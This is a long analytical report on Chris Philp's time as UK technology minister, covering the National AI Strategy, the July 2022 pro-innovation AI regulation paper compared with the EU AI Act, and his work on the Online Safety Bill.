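# Chris Philp and the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation, 2021–22

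## Philp as technology minister: the National AI Strategy and the case for minimal regulation

Chris Philp is a British Conservative politician who was minister for technology and the digital economy from September 2021 to July 2022. During that time the UK government settled on what it called a pro-innovation approach to regulating artificial intelligence. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would each deal with AI in their own field, and Parliament would pass no general AI law. Philp launched the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that promised a position on regulation, and argued publicly for minimal regulation for the rest of his time in the post. The policy paper setting out the approach appeared on 18 July 2022, eleven days after he resigned.

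Philp studied physics at Oxford and worked for the consultancy McKinsey before he co-founded Blueheath, a distribution firm, in 2000. The firm floated on AIM, London's junior stock market, merged with the wholesaler Booker in 2007 and is now part of Tesco. Philp has been MP for Croydon South since 2015. He held junior posts at the Ministry of Justice and the Home Office before becoming technology minister. He later spent a few weeks in Liz Truss's cabinet, served as policing minister from October 2022 to July 2024, and became shadow Home Secretary, the opposition's spokesman on policing and immigration, in November 2024.

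### What a junior minister decides

Philp was a parliamentary under-secretary of state at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the lowest of the three ministerial ranks described in the Institute for Government's *Government ministers*. Above him were ministers of state and the Secretary of State, who heads the department. Under-secretaries take bills through Parliament, speak for the department and decide individual cases and narrow questions, but they seldom make the politically important decisions. The institute's research on four older programmes, including Sure Start children's centres and automatic enrolment into pensions, suggests that junior ministers also matter a good deal to how a policy works in practice, while the Secretary of State typically provides political cover.

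Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State, presented the strategy to Parliament, and she and the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, put their names to the opening pages of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). She also made the written statement to MPs, published as the UK Parliament's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). Philp gave the launch speech, answered written questions about AI that MPs had addressed to her, and appeared before select committees. AI was one part of a wide brief, which the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee listed as digital and technology policy, online safety, international strategy, gambling and lotteries, and legislation (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). When the chair asked him when Ofcom, the communications regulator, would get a new head, Philp replied that the matter was "with the Secretary of State". His speeches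 are therefore good evidence of what the government wanted people to hear about AI, but weaker evidence that he had decided it himself.

### The strategy he launched

Philp inherited the National AI Strategy. The AI Council, a group of outside advisers from industry and universities, had called for a national strategy in January 2021, and the Office for AI, a unit that DCMS shared with the business department, led the work while Philp's predecessor, Matt Warman, was minister. Philp took over on 16 September 2021 (the UK Government's *The Rt Hon Chris Philp MP* gives the 17th) and spoke at the launch on 22 September, at the AI Summit during London Tech Week. He had been in the job for less than a week, so he can have had little influence on the text.

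The plan had three pillars. The first was investment in the long-term needs of AI research and business: skilled people, data, computing power and finance. The second was the spread of AI to every sector and region, and the third was governance, meaning regulation, technical standards and international rules. The UK Government's *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower* included commitments to a national research and innovation programme, a review of the country's computing capacity, a consultation on copyright and patents, and a scheme to develop AI outside London and the South East in fields such as energy and farming. The £2.3 billion that Philp cited in his speech was money the government had already invested since 2014. The trade body techUK said on the day, in *UK National AI Strategy launched today* (2021), that a delivery plan after the Spending Review would set out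 the level of investment.

The government promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022 but had not yet decided what it would contain. Britain already had a sector-based approach, in which each regulator applies its existing powers to AI in its own field. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, deals with a bank's use of AI, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency with a diagnostic tool. In 2018 ministers had agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate".

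The UK Government gave four reasons for keeping this approach. First, most harms from AI are older harms in a new form, and the part of a system that counts as AI keeps changing, so it is hard to define what a law about AI should cover. Second, uses of AI differ so much that someone would have to work out the details case by case even under a general law. Third, regulators had already started to respond, and could move faster than a government trying to agree one regime for every sector. Fourth, AI arrives together with other changes, such as the dominance of large platforms, so a regulator will understand the risk better by looking at the whole use of a product than by trying to isolate the AI.

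The same chapter lists problems with the existing approach. Regulators in different sectors could make contradictory demands. Their remits overlapped, which made it unclear who was responsible and left some problems unaddressed. Debate could narrow to data protection because it was the prominent cross-sector law, although many AI risks do not involve personal data. International bodies might also set the rules before Britain had a consistent position. The government asked whether the existing approach was adequate and named three options for the white paper: remove rules that evidence showed to be needless barriers, keep the sector-based approach, or add cross-sector principles or rules specific to AI.

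### The launch speech and its test for harm

Philp sounded more certain about regulation than the National AI Strategy did. In *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit launching the National AI Strategy* (2021), he promised a position on regulation "within the next few months" and outlined what it would be. The government would "seek to keep regulatory intervention to a minimum", would generally use existing structures, and would bring a "permissive mindset" to the subject, "while avoiding any public harm where there is evidence it exists". This is compatible with two of the strategy's three options, having fewer rules and relying on existing regulators. He did not mention the third, new cross-sector principles. techUK reported his line on minimal intervention, then pointed out that the strategy itself suggested there might be a case for more cross-cutting regulation. techUK thought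 technology-specific rules undesirable but was willing to discuss cross-sector principles.

Philp ran together two separate ideas. Sector-based regulation concerns who regulates, while light-touch regulation, the phrase he came to prefer, concerns how much they demand. Light-touch regulation means few duties, low compliance costs, and freedom to proceed unless someone shows a reason to stop. A sector regulator can be very strict, as in the licensing of medicines. The four reasons in the strategy nearly all support leaving AI to sector regulators, but they give little support to the further claim that those regulators should ask for as little as possible.

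The last clause of Philp's formula matters most. If the state acts on harm only "where there is evidence it exists", anyone who wants a rule must provide that evidence, which they cannot do for a harm that has not yet occurred. One could read him more generously and count a failed laboratory test or a near miss as evidence of future harm. He did not say which he meant, but the present tense favours the stricter reading.

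There is a decent case for such a test, because people who write rules early have to guess which uses of a technology will turn out badly, and a wrong guess can keep useful products from being built. Waiting does little damage when harm is gradual and reversible. If a tool for sorting job applications marks down women, someone can measure the effect, and the firm can correct or withdraw the tool. The test works badly for sudden or irreversible harms, because the evidence arrives at the same time as the damage. It also depends on someone collecting the evidence. A developer with no duty to test a system or report its failures will produce less evidence, and a regulator may then wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

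In the National AI Strategy, which Philp was launching, the government put the economic and social effects of existing systems first, but it also took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with abilities as broad as a human being's, and non-aligned means that its aims do not match what people want from it. The government took "the firm stance" that it must watch the technology's development and steer it in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". The strategy included a warning that serious problems could come well before AGI. The Office for AI was to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety across government, and new horizon-scanning work was to follow within six months. Officials were also to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks.

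The speech mentioned none of these commitments. Strictly speaking, the strategy and the speech are compatible, since the commitments were all to study or monitor, and none put a duty on companies that build AI. The government would look ahead, and it would regulate once harm had occurred. But neither the strategy nor the speech said what officials would have to find, short of actual harm, before a regulator acted.

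### The argument in Parliament

Two months later, on 23 November 2021, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Philp about digital regulation. He told them that a new approach to AI would come early the next year and would be "pro-innovation and light-touch". He argued that excessive regulation could stifle innovation and drive firms to other countries, and that consumers would face higher prices or worse services. He also warned that a fixed set of rules would go out of date. That is a good reason to have rules that regulators can revise quickly, but it does not show that the rules should be few or mild.

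Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative technology minister, asked about principles-based regulation, in which the law states broad aims and the regulator fills in the detail. Philp supported the approach and gave the Online Safety Bill as an example. Under the Bill, Parliament would set broad duties and Ofcom would write, and later update, the codes of practice. He did not say whether the principles for AI would also have the force of law, as the duties in the Bill would.

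Baroness Buscombe then put it to him that AI "does not fit" current regulation, and Philp agreed, having just said that people could use it in ways the rules had not anticipated. That sits awkwardly with his preference for existing structures. His answer was that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of four regulators covering competition, data protection, finance and communications, could sort out overlaps between them. The committee had wanted a body with statutory powers to oversee regulators. Philp thought the voluntary forum was quicker to set up and easier to adapt. He also distrusted reorganisation in general, because officials who fear for their jobs or their territory stop attending to their work. He wanted evidence of harm before introducing a new rule, but required a stronger case for a new institution, saying he would change the structure only for "a very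 compelling and overwhelming case".

Philp conceded more on foresight than he had in September. Viscount Colville reported that some witnesses thought it a waste of time for regulators to scan the horizon for new technologies. Philp disagreed. He said some technologies, possibly including AI, had already had "unexpected inequality impacts" on particular groups, which nobody would have predicted without sitting down to think. He wanted "thorough and quite imaginative consideration" of what new technology might do in areas such as healthcare. He had accepted unequal treatment as a harm from the start. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 27 September, Philp (2021) had promised to involve regulators and equalities groups in the work on AI governance. His evidence to the Lords softens the launch-day test, since he wanted officials to imagine harms before they appear, but it leaves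 open what a regulator should do with a plausible forecast.

Near the end of Philp's time in office, an MP or peer asked what assessment the department had made of AI's effect on jobs for performers and creative workers. Philp (2022), in *Arts*, answered on 13 June 2022 that AI would change jobs across the economy, and gave examples of ingenious uses, including the recreation of Luke Skywalker's voice in the television series *The Mandalorian*. He mentioned "safeguarding against risks associated with increasing automation", but cited no assessment and proposed no protection. The measures he listed were training, a forthcoming plan for growth in the creative industries, and a programme to speed up AI adoption that might include those industries.

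### Brexit and the European comparison

Philp made his fullest economic argument for light regulation in Manchester, in *Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy speech at Digital City Festival*, published on 9 March 2022. He had opposed leaving the European Union before the 2016 referendum, but he now presented light regulation as an advantage Britain could gain from having left. He said the EU had over-regulated genetically modified organisms, so innovation went mainly to the United States, and that it was in danger of doing the same with data. "Similarly with AI", he said, Britain could take a proportionate approach and let innovation "safely flourish".

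Genetically modified crops were a pointed choice because they are the standard example of European lawmakers requiring approval before sale without waiting for proof of harm, the reverse of the test Philp had set out in September. He gave no figures for what Europe had lost, and he did not argue that AI resembles a crop in the respects that matter. In the same speech, he supported new law in an area where there was evidence of harm, announcing a legal duty on the largest platforms to protect people from fraudulent advertisements. He justified the duty by saying that online fraud affects millions of people every year.

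Philp said little about the EU's AI Act, the law with which he seems to have been comparing the UK's approach. The European Commission had proposed the Act, a single law with duties graded by risk, in April 2021. He did not name it in his launch speech, before the Lords or in Manchester. The nearest he came in November was a remark about "oppressive or heavy-handed" regulation in some jurisdictions, and another about countries with a Napoleonic legal code. When Lord Vaizey asked whether he had a particular country in mind, he said no. The department had taken a neutral line before he arrived. *Artificial Intelligence* (Whittingdale, 2021), a written answer of 26 July by another DCMS minister, noted the proposal "with interest" and left its future to the EU institutions. *UK government announces plan to regulate artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, cited Philp's promise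 of minimal intervention among the signs of a potentially significant divergence from the EU. That is a fair inference from his general argument, but he did not criticise any provision in the European text.

In September 2021 the government had promised the white paper for early 2022, and Philp repeated that date to the Lords. By the time he spoke at AI UK, a conference run by the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the date had slipped to "later this year". In *International collaboration on AI and data governance*, published on 23 March 2022, Philp called himself "the Minister who launched this Strategy" and said he was proud of the progress since. The governance work he could point to was a roadmap for AI assurance (checking AI systems and vouching for them) and a new body concerned with technical standards.

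### The AI Standards Hub

A technical standard is a published agreement on how to do something well, such as testing an AI system for accuracy or managing the risks of the AI a company uses. International organisations such as the ISO develop standards by consensus in a process led by industry, and firms are generally free to ignore them. Standards matter more in a country without an AI law because they can serve some of the same purposes. They can give auditors the criteria they need to inspect an AI system. Customers can write them into contracts, and regulators can accept them as a way of meeting existing duties in, for example, equality or product safety law. Many of the firms concerned buy AI from someone else and have little means of examining it. A survey of 2,000 firms for the Office for AI put the number of UK businesses already using at least one AI technology at 432,000.

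Philp announced the pilot of an AI Standards Hub on 12 January 2022. According to the UK Government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the Alan Turing Institute would lead it, with support from the British Standards Institution, which represents the UK in international standards bodies, and the National Physical Laboratory, the national centre for measurement. The Hub was to get more British organisations involved in writing international standards, rather than write rules itself. The partners would gather information about existing and planned standards in one place, bring people together through events and an online platform, produce training and guidance, and explore working with similar projects abroad. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 1 March, Philp (2022) described standards, assurance and regulation as "mutually complementary".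 He expected the pilot to complete its first activities by the end of 2022, followed by a review.

The Hub launched fully in October 2022, three months after Philp had left the department. His successor, Damian Collins, spoke for the government. According to Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* (2022), the Hub opened with an online platform on standards and related policy, and plans for training and research. The British Standards Institution singled out ISO/IEC 42001, a forthcoming standard on how organisations manage their AI, as one of the most important for businesses of any size.

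Relying on standards favours the companies with the most at stake, which can afford to send experts to the committees, while the people affected by an AI system usually cannot. A careless firm can then ignore whatever the committees agree. Technical committees are also poorly suited to some questions. Engineers can standardise a way of measuring whether a lending system treats two groups differently, but how much difference a society should tolerate is a political question.

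The Hub's supporters had an answer to the first complaint. The Turing Institute was to hold roundtables with a wide range of organisations before the pilot began, the training was meant for newcomers to the process, and the British Standards Institution promised to work with consumer groups as well as industry. Wider participation may well produce better standards, but a reluctant firm will follow them only if a buyer or a regulator insists. The government had warned in the strategy that some problems would fall between regulators, and in those gaps standards are only advisory.

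## The July 2022 policy paper: how the system was meant to work

Philp resigned on 7 July 2022, amid the wave of resignations that ended Boris Johnson's premiership. According to SBC News' *Chris Philp resigns from DCMS as Boris affairs hinder gambling White Paper* (2022), he told Johnson that Johnson should go and that he could no longer serve in the government. Damian Collins took over the technology brief the next day. On 18 July the government published DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), with a foreword by Nadine Dorries. Collins was the minister quoted in the press release, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, and neither document names Philp.

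Collins had been in the job for ten days, so officials must have done nearly all the work while Philp was the minister. Philp's own contribution is harder to identify from either the paper's wording or its substance. Dorries promised a "light-touch" framework, as Philp had to the Lords, but ministers had called their digital policy "pro-innovation" before he arrived. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes the phrase from a July 2021 foreword by Oliver Dowden, Dorries's predecessor. The policy paper's reliance on existing regulators and its demand for evidence match Philp's speeches, but its main new element, a set of cross-sector principles, was the option he had left out when he launched the National AI Strategy.

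DCMS called the July paper "emerging thinking" and invited comments until 26 September. The department postponed the white paper, which Philp had promised for early 2022, until late that year.

### Which systems the framework covered

DCMS proposed to cover systems that combine two traits, adaptiveness and autonomy, rather than define AI. An adaptive system has learned its task from data, so no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Its makers may be unable to explain a particular result, and faults in the data can reappear in its output. An autonomous system acts without a person intending or controlling each decision, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. A self-driving car has both traits. A spreadsheet that scores people by a formula its author typed in is not adaptive, so it would presumably not be covered.

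Each regulator could then write a more detailed definition of AI for its own field. Officials thought a single fixed definition, like the one in the EU's proposal, was too coarse. They still wanted a common description, because without one firms would not know what the rules covered and judges might end up deciding case by case.

The rules would apply to uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same image-recognition method can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, but only the second use needs a medical regulator. DCMS argued that one list of risks for the whole economy would miss such differences and soon go out of date.

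### Six principles and a preference for guidance

To keep the regulators roughly in step, DCMS proposed six cross-sector principles, which it based on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies:

1. AI should be safe, with precautions that match the actual risk and are comparable with those for products without AI.
2. It should be secure and, in normal use, do what its makers claim. Someone should test this, and the data should be relevant and representative.
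3. It should be suitably transparent and explainable. In a high-risk setting, such as a tribunal, a regulator might forbid decisions that nobody can explain.
4. It should be fair. Decisions that matter a great deal to people, such as those on insurance, credit or jobs, should be justifiable and not arbitrary.
5. An identifiable person or company should always be responsible for what it does.
6. People should still be able to contest an outcome that affects them.

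Regulators such as Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would decide what each principle meant in their field and whether firms had to act on it. A regulator could conclude that fairness was irrelevant to some uses. DCMS wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first. Regulators could also set up sandboxes, where a business can test a product before selling it.

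The principles would not be written into law at first. Ministers would ask regulators to apply them, and a regulator could enforce them only as far as its existing powers allowed. The government blurred this point in the press release by describing six principles "that regulators must apply". In the paper itself, DCMS said the principles would "not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations". It did not rule out later legislation, perhaps to coordinate regulators or update their powers, but it expected to create new powers only where nothing else would deal with a high-impact risk.

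### Real risks and hypothetical ones

DCMS kept a milder version of Philp's demand for evidence of harm, one that let regulators act before anyone was hurt. The department asked them to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and to avoid controls on uses with low or hypothetical risk.

The weakness of this advice is that it treats low and hypothetical risks alike. A low risk is understood and judged to be small, while a hypothetical risk has not yet appeared and could be very large. DCMS did promise to look for long-term dangers as well as immediate ones, and in Hansard's *AI* (2022) the government told MPs it was prepared to "identify and mitigate new risks as they emerge". But a regulator who took the advice literally would do nothing about a danger the forecasters had spotted until it stopped being hypothetical. The paper also contains nothing on artificial general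 intelligence, although the government had said ten months earlier that it took the long-term risk seriously.

### The EU AI Act as proposed in 2021

The EU's parliament and member governments were still working on the European Commission's proposal when the British paper came out. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, officials had considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI. They chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for most others.

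The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) would have banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities, and banned live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children. Some low-risk systems, including those that talk to people, would only have had to make clear that they were machines. Most of the law concerned high-risk systems, which were safety components in products such as medical devices, and listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing.

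The British government exaggerated how much its plan differed from the EU's. It said in the press release that the EU was giving responsibility to "a central regulatory body". In fact, the Commission had proposed central rules with national enforcement, much of it by existing authorities. Financial supervisors, for example, would have checked the AI that banks use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that the Commission did not generally expect governments to set up new authorities, and that guidance from the proposed European AI board would be only advisory. The Commission could also add uses to the high-risk list, but only within its eight areas.

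The UK government and the European Commission also differed less than one might expect on evidence. The Commission said its list contained uses whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so soon. It too wanted some evidence before regulating, but it would accept a reasonable forecast as evidence.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The tool was trained on records of past hires, most of whom were men, and it ranks women lower. An employer in Leeds uses it and turns down a woman who would have done the job well.

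Hiring in Britain has no regulator of its own, as banking and medicines do, so the case would fall mainly to two cross-sector bodies. The ICO would be involved because the tool processes personal data. Linklaters' *UK proposes “light touch” approach for regulating artificial intelligence* mentions that the ICO had already promised to investigate the use of algorithms to sift job applications. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would be involved because the law forbids sex discrimination.

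The binding duties would come from existing laws. Data protection law would apply to the developer when it trained the tool on personal records, and to the employer when it used the tool. Equality law would apply if the ranking led to discrimination. Regulators could also write guidance based on the six principles, perhaps advising employers to compare men's and women's scores. Nobody would have to approve the tool, or show that it was fair, before it went on sale.

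The applicant could complain to the ICO, which can impose fines, or take the employer to an employment tribunal. The equality commission cannot fine anyone, as DCMS acknowledged in a footnote. But she would first have to suspect that software had ranked her, and then show that it treated women worse, which would be hard because the employer and the developer held the evidence. The sixth principle, on contesting outcomes, might prompt a regulator to help her, but DCMS did not intend the principles to create "an extensive new framework of rights for individuals". According to GRC World Forums, a publisher on compliance and risk, the data protection bill that the government introduced the same day would also substantially amend the existing rules on automated decisions.

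If the employer were in Berlin, the European Commission's proposal would treat the tool as high-risk, because it would be used to recruit and select people. The developer would have most of the duties and would have to meet them before selling the tool. It would have to assess foreseeable risks, test the tool, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the tool so that a person could oversee it. It would also have to register the tool in a public EU database. The employer would have to monitor the tool and tell the developer about new risks or malfunctions.

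A national market surveillance authority, the type of body that enforces product safety law, could demand information or take the tool off the market. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius put the maximum fine for breaking the data-quality rules at €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer that built the tool for its own use would also take on the developer's duties.

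The EU proposal would have given the rejected applicant surprisingly little help. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that it gave people affected by an AI system no right to complain to the authority and no new right to sue. She would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law, much as she would in Leeds. *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), published on the law blog Regulating for Globalization, agreed that AI used at work should count as high-risk but described the proposal as far from sufficient to protect workers.

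The European rules would have made more difference before she applied. The developer would have had to look for bias while it could still fix the tool, and an inspector could have read its records. Even this protection depended heavily on trust. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected that developers would assess their own compliance, against standards written by technical bodies with no experience of fundamental rights.

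### Who answers for a general-purpose model

By 2022, the developer of the hiring tool could build on a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 instead of training its own. Other companies were using the same model for different purposes. DCMS named GPT-3 and two other such models in a footnote, and listed risks that included harmful output, loss of privacy and the repetition of biases from the training data.

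It also described an imaginary start-up that had built a customer-service platform on a language model and wanted to move into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The start-up was holding back because it did not know which rules would apply or what they would cost. Under the new framework, the regulators in those fields would issue coordinated guidance that the start-up could use to plan.

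That would help the start-up, but it leaves open who would deal with the company that made the model. If the model is biased against women, the ICO might find the fault in hiring and the Financial Conduct Authority might find it in lending. Each would naturally turn to the firm using the model, which may be unable to correct it. DCMS said the principles could apply to anyone in the "AI lifecycle" whose activities created a risk, and the ICO could ask the model's maker about personal data in the training set. But no regulator had the job of examining the model as a whole. The fifth principle required someone to be responsible but didn't specify which company in the chain.

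The Commission had not solved this problem either. Its proposal classified a system by its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. The proposal would at least have identified a responsible firm, but quite possibly the wrong one. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who also used GPT-3 as an example, warned that a firm adapting such a model could take on the full duties of a provider without the expertise to carry them out.

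Jess Whittlestone, responding to the call for views on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked the government to deal with this in the white paper. Her *Response to “Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI”* pointed to a trend towards increasingly general-purpose systems and recommended that a central body monitor AI progress. DCMS had promised some monitoring of its own, chiefly to find out whether the framework was working.

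### The government's case and its critics

The government's economic argument, that uncertainty and heavy rules put companies off, had some support. GRC World Forums cites Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, who predicted that entrepreneurs and investors would avoid the fields that the EU called high-risk. The same article quotes Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, who criticised the British paper. She called its six principles "pretty much mom and apple pie for AI regulation", and said that Brazil, Canada, China and the EU all thought legislation was necessary to produce AI that people would trust and buy.

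The Oxford University Politics Blog made a related point about hiring. A biased tool that turns away the best candidate also harms the employer, and that mistake is not innovation. Binding rules cost money, but they may also create enough trust to pay for themselves. DCMS estimated neither effect, so its claim that light-touch regulation would produce more innovation was largely an assertion.

The case for speed and fit, carried over from the National AI Strategy, was stronger. Whittlestone agreed that a context-driven approach had many advantages. Onfido, an identity-checking company, told Biometric Update (*UK government positions itself away from EU on AI regulation*) that the EU's rules might treat low-risk anti-fraud tools as high-risk. It welcomed the use of expert regulators, provided this did not make regulation less consistent.

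The government was slow to use the flexibility it praised. In December 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulate to innovate* noted that the UK had yet to commit to an approach while others were drafting legislation. Seven months later, the policy paper gave companies only six draft principles and promised another paper.

Whittlestone also expected some harms to fall between regulators, such as those from using AI in scientific research that could serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. DCMS had listed gaps among the problems with the existing system and asked respondents which mattered most. It was less receptive to worries about weak powers. It accepted that some regulators might be unable to apply the principles and said it would consider changes for individual bodies, but saw no need for all regulators to have equal powers. That is reasonable in general, since a medicines regulator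 needs powers that an equality body does not, but it is less convincing for the hiring tool, where the main complaint is sex discrimination and the equality regulator cannot issue a fine.

The most awkward evidence came from The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, which the government's own Office for AI had commissioned and which was published on the same day as the policy paper. It drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and found that many regulators were at an early stage in dealing with AI. They lacked knowledge, skills and money, struggled to attract and keep specialists, and did not coordinate enough with one another. Existing forums met only some of these needs and covered only some regulators. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which Philp had relied on when he spoke to the Lords, included the ICO but not the equality commission,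 so it could not by itself have coordinated the two main regulators in the hiring case.

The researchers proposed a shared hub to provide training, look for gaps and pool experts. Regulators would join voluntarily, and the hub would sit in a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. The Turing Institute fits that description well. The researchers' diagnosis is still credible, because it came from the regulators and DCMS accepted much of it. DCMS replied that it would consider pooled expertise and secondments from universities and industry. It offered no budget or timetable for either, although the design depended on regulators being able to judge AI systems for themselves.

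British companies with customers in Europe would face the EU's rules whatever the UK government decided. The European Commission intended its law to cover foreign developers who sold AI systems in the EU, and also those whose systems ran outside the EU if the results were used inside it. The Leeds employer's supplier would therefore have to meet the European requirements before selling the same tool in Berlin, and might not think it worth making a second version for Britain. Linklaters thought the EU's stricter rules could become the standard in practice. Mariano delli Santi of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told GRC World Forums that firms might adopt practices that suited loose British rules and then find that they were illegal abroad.

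DCMS answered that it would work through the OECD, the Council of Europe and standards bodies to make different countries' rules compatible, and it asked businesses about the difficulties of operating under several regimes. Compatible standards would save an exporter some duplicated work but would not exempt it from the European checks. Lighter rules would mainly benefit firms that sold only in Britain.

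## Philp on the Online Safety Bill and police facial recognition

Philp favoured light regulation of AI but not of social media. As technology minister he took the Online Safety Bill through its second reading and committee stage in the Commons, and he wanted companies that broke it to face fines in the billions. As policing minister he urged police forces to use facial recognition far more often and said that existing law was enough to control it. He had promised at the launch of the National AI Strategy to prevent harm where there was evidence of it, and these two cases show what he accepted as evidence and who he thought should supply it.

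### What the Bill required of platforms

The Bill applied to services where users can see one another's posts, to search engines and to pornography sites. The government estimated that it would cover 25,100 platforms, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2022). Each company would first have to assess the risk that users would encounter illegal material and, if children were likely to use the service, material harmful to them. It would then have to run systems that reduced those risks. Ofcom would write codes of practice on how to do this, and could fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global revenue. A company that failed to comply could also lose access to British users.

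The largest platforms would also have to explain in their terms and conditions how they treated material that was legal but harmful to adults, such as racist abuse that fell short of a crime. They would then have to follow those terms.

The codes were not binding. In the second reading debate of 19 April 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *2nd reading* (2022), the Labour MP Darren Jones asked why, and Philp replied that the duties were mandatory and the codes only illustrated ways of meeting them. He had gone further in November 2021, saying in the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) that a company departing from a code would bear the "burden of proof" for showing that its own method was equivalent.

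This was much stricter than what the government proposed for AI in July 2022. Social media companies themselves would have to look for dangers, collect evidence of harm and show their findings to a regulator.

### Recommendation algorithms

To show that social media had already done harm, Philp often cited Molly Russell, a schoolgirl who killed herself after seeing material about suicide on Instagram. He told the Joint Committee that children in his own constituency had seen similar content. He also relied on evidence about Facebook from Frances Haugen, a former employee. He believed social media firms were letting their algorithms "run rampant", showing children whatever kept them engaged and made money. He said in a June 2022 debate, included in Parallel Parliament's *39 Chris Philp debates*, that the companies had "consistently prioritised profit over protection".

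Philp wanted social media companies to face inspection backed by fines. In a 2022 New Statesman article, *The public deserves protection from social media giants' greed*, he wrote that the companies had had ample chances to regulate themselves, and that Ofcom would be able to examine how their algorithms worked.

The Bill therefore met his own test, but he also wanted it to cover harms for which nobody yet had evidence. Alex Davies-Jones, who led for Labour in committee, complained that the Bill did not address how AI would fit into it. Philp answered that it was "tech agnostic". Its duties concerned companies and harms without mentioning particular technologies, so they would apply to inventions that MPs could not foresee.

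The Bill was less general than that suggests, because it listed the kinds of service it covered. Philp said in the same speech that app stores were outside it, since they offered neither search nor contact between users. Dame Maria Miller, a Conservative, had asked about software that alters photographs of women to make them look naked, and he did not answer her. By his reasoning about app stores, a program that made such images but offered no way to share them might also have been outside the Bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) describes MPs still calling for changes in May 2026. Among other things, they wanted public authorities to have access to social media algorithms. Philp had said the Bill would provide that access.

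### The amendments he resisted

The committee examined the Bill line by line for about 26 hours. Woods, Perrin and colleagues (2022) report in *What's next?* that the government accepted no Opposition amendments, although Philp expressed sympathy with a great many. The fact-checking charity Full Fact complained in *The Government must start listening to concerns on Online Safety Bill* (2022) that Philp repeatedly agreed with the principle of an amendment and then refused it.

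Labour wanted a company's board, or a named senior manager, to approve its risk assessments. Barbara Keeley argued that this would make directors take child safety seriously. Philp replied that the Bill already required companies to consider their governance, and that directors knew about the risks anyway, since big questions at Meta went "all the way up to Mark Zuckerberg". He thought only huge fines and the threat of disconnection would change their behaviour. He was probably right that directors knew, but formal approval also makes it easier to hold somebody responsible afterwards.

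Labour also wanted companies to publish their risk assessments so that charities could check them. Meta had refused to share its assessments with a coalition of 60 child protection organisations. Philp objected that a full assessment would show criminals where a platform was weak, and pointed to the annual transparency reports that Ofcom would demand from larger companies. That risk is a good reason to withhold some passages, but not the whole assessment. Parliament later required the largest platforms to publish a summary.

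Philp was also determined to keep the Secretary of State's power, under clause 40, to tell Ofcom to change a code "for reasons of public policy". John Nicolson of the Scottish National Party proposed deleting those words (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Philp said that ministers would use the power only in exceptional circumstances, but Woods and colleagues pointed out that the Bill contained no such limit.

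Philp conceded more on flashing images, which people had sent online to trigger seizures in people with epilepsy. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP, proposed making this a separate offence. Philp rejected her wording, but Conservative MPs also pressed him, and he promised that the government would create the offence, without saying in which bill. The Online Safety Act eventually included it.

### Free speech

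Philp called legal but harmful content the "most difficult area of the Bill" in evidence published by the UK Parliament. Critics thought companies would remove lawful posts to avoid penalties. The Christian Institute's *Commons hears free speech concerns over Online Safety Bill* reports that the Conservative MP Adam Afriyie warned about the incentive financial penalties would create, and notes that ministers would decide which material counted as harmful.

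Philp told the Commons in April, "We are not compelling, we are not censoring". His ConservativeHome article *The Online Safety Bill will not endanger free speech* (2022) argued that the Bill would protect speech from social media companies. Facebook, he wrote, had removed accurate health advice along with covid misinformation. Under the Bill, users could appeal against such removals, and platforms would have a legal duty to have regard to free expression. Toby Young of the Free Speech Union replied on the same site a week later with *Don't be fooled. The Online Safety Bill poses a grave threat* (2022), in which he noted that the committee had not invited his organisation or others like it to give evidence.

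Philp had a better answer to the charge that the bill would force platforms to remove lawful posts than to the worry that it would encourage them to. A platform could lawfully allow offensive posts, but one that banned them and missed some would risk a penalty. The cheapest precaution would be to let software delete anything doubtful. The Society of Editors' *MPs reiterate call for enhanced freedom of expression safeguards* (2022) raised the same fear about valid news stories. A right of appeal helps only after a story has been deleted, which may be too late for news.

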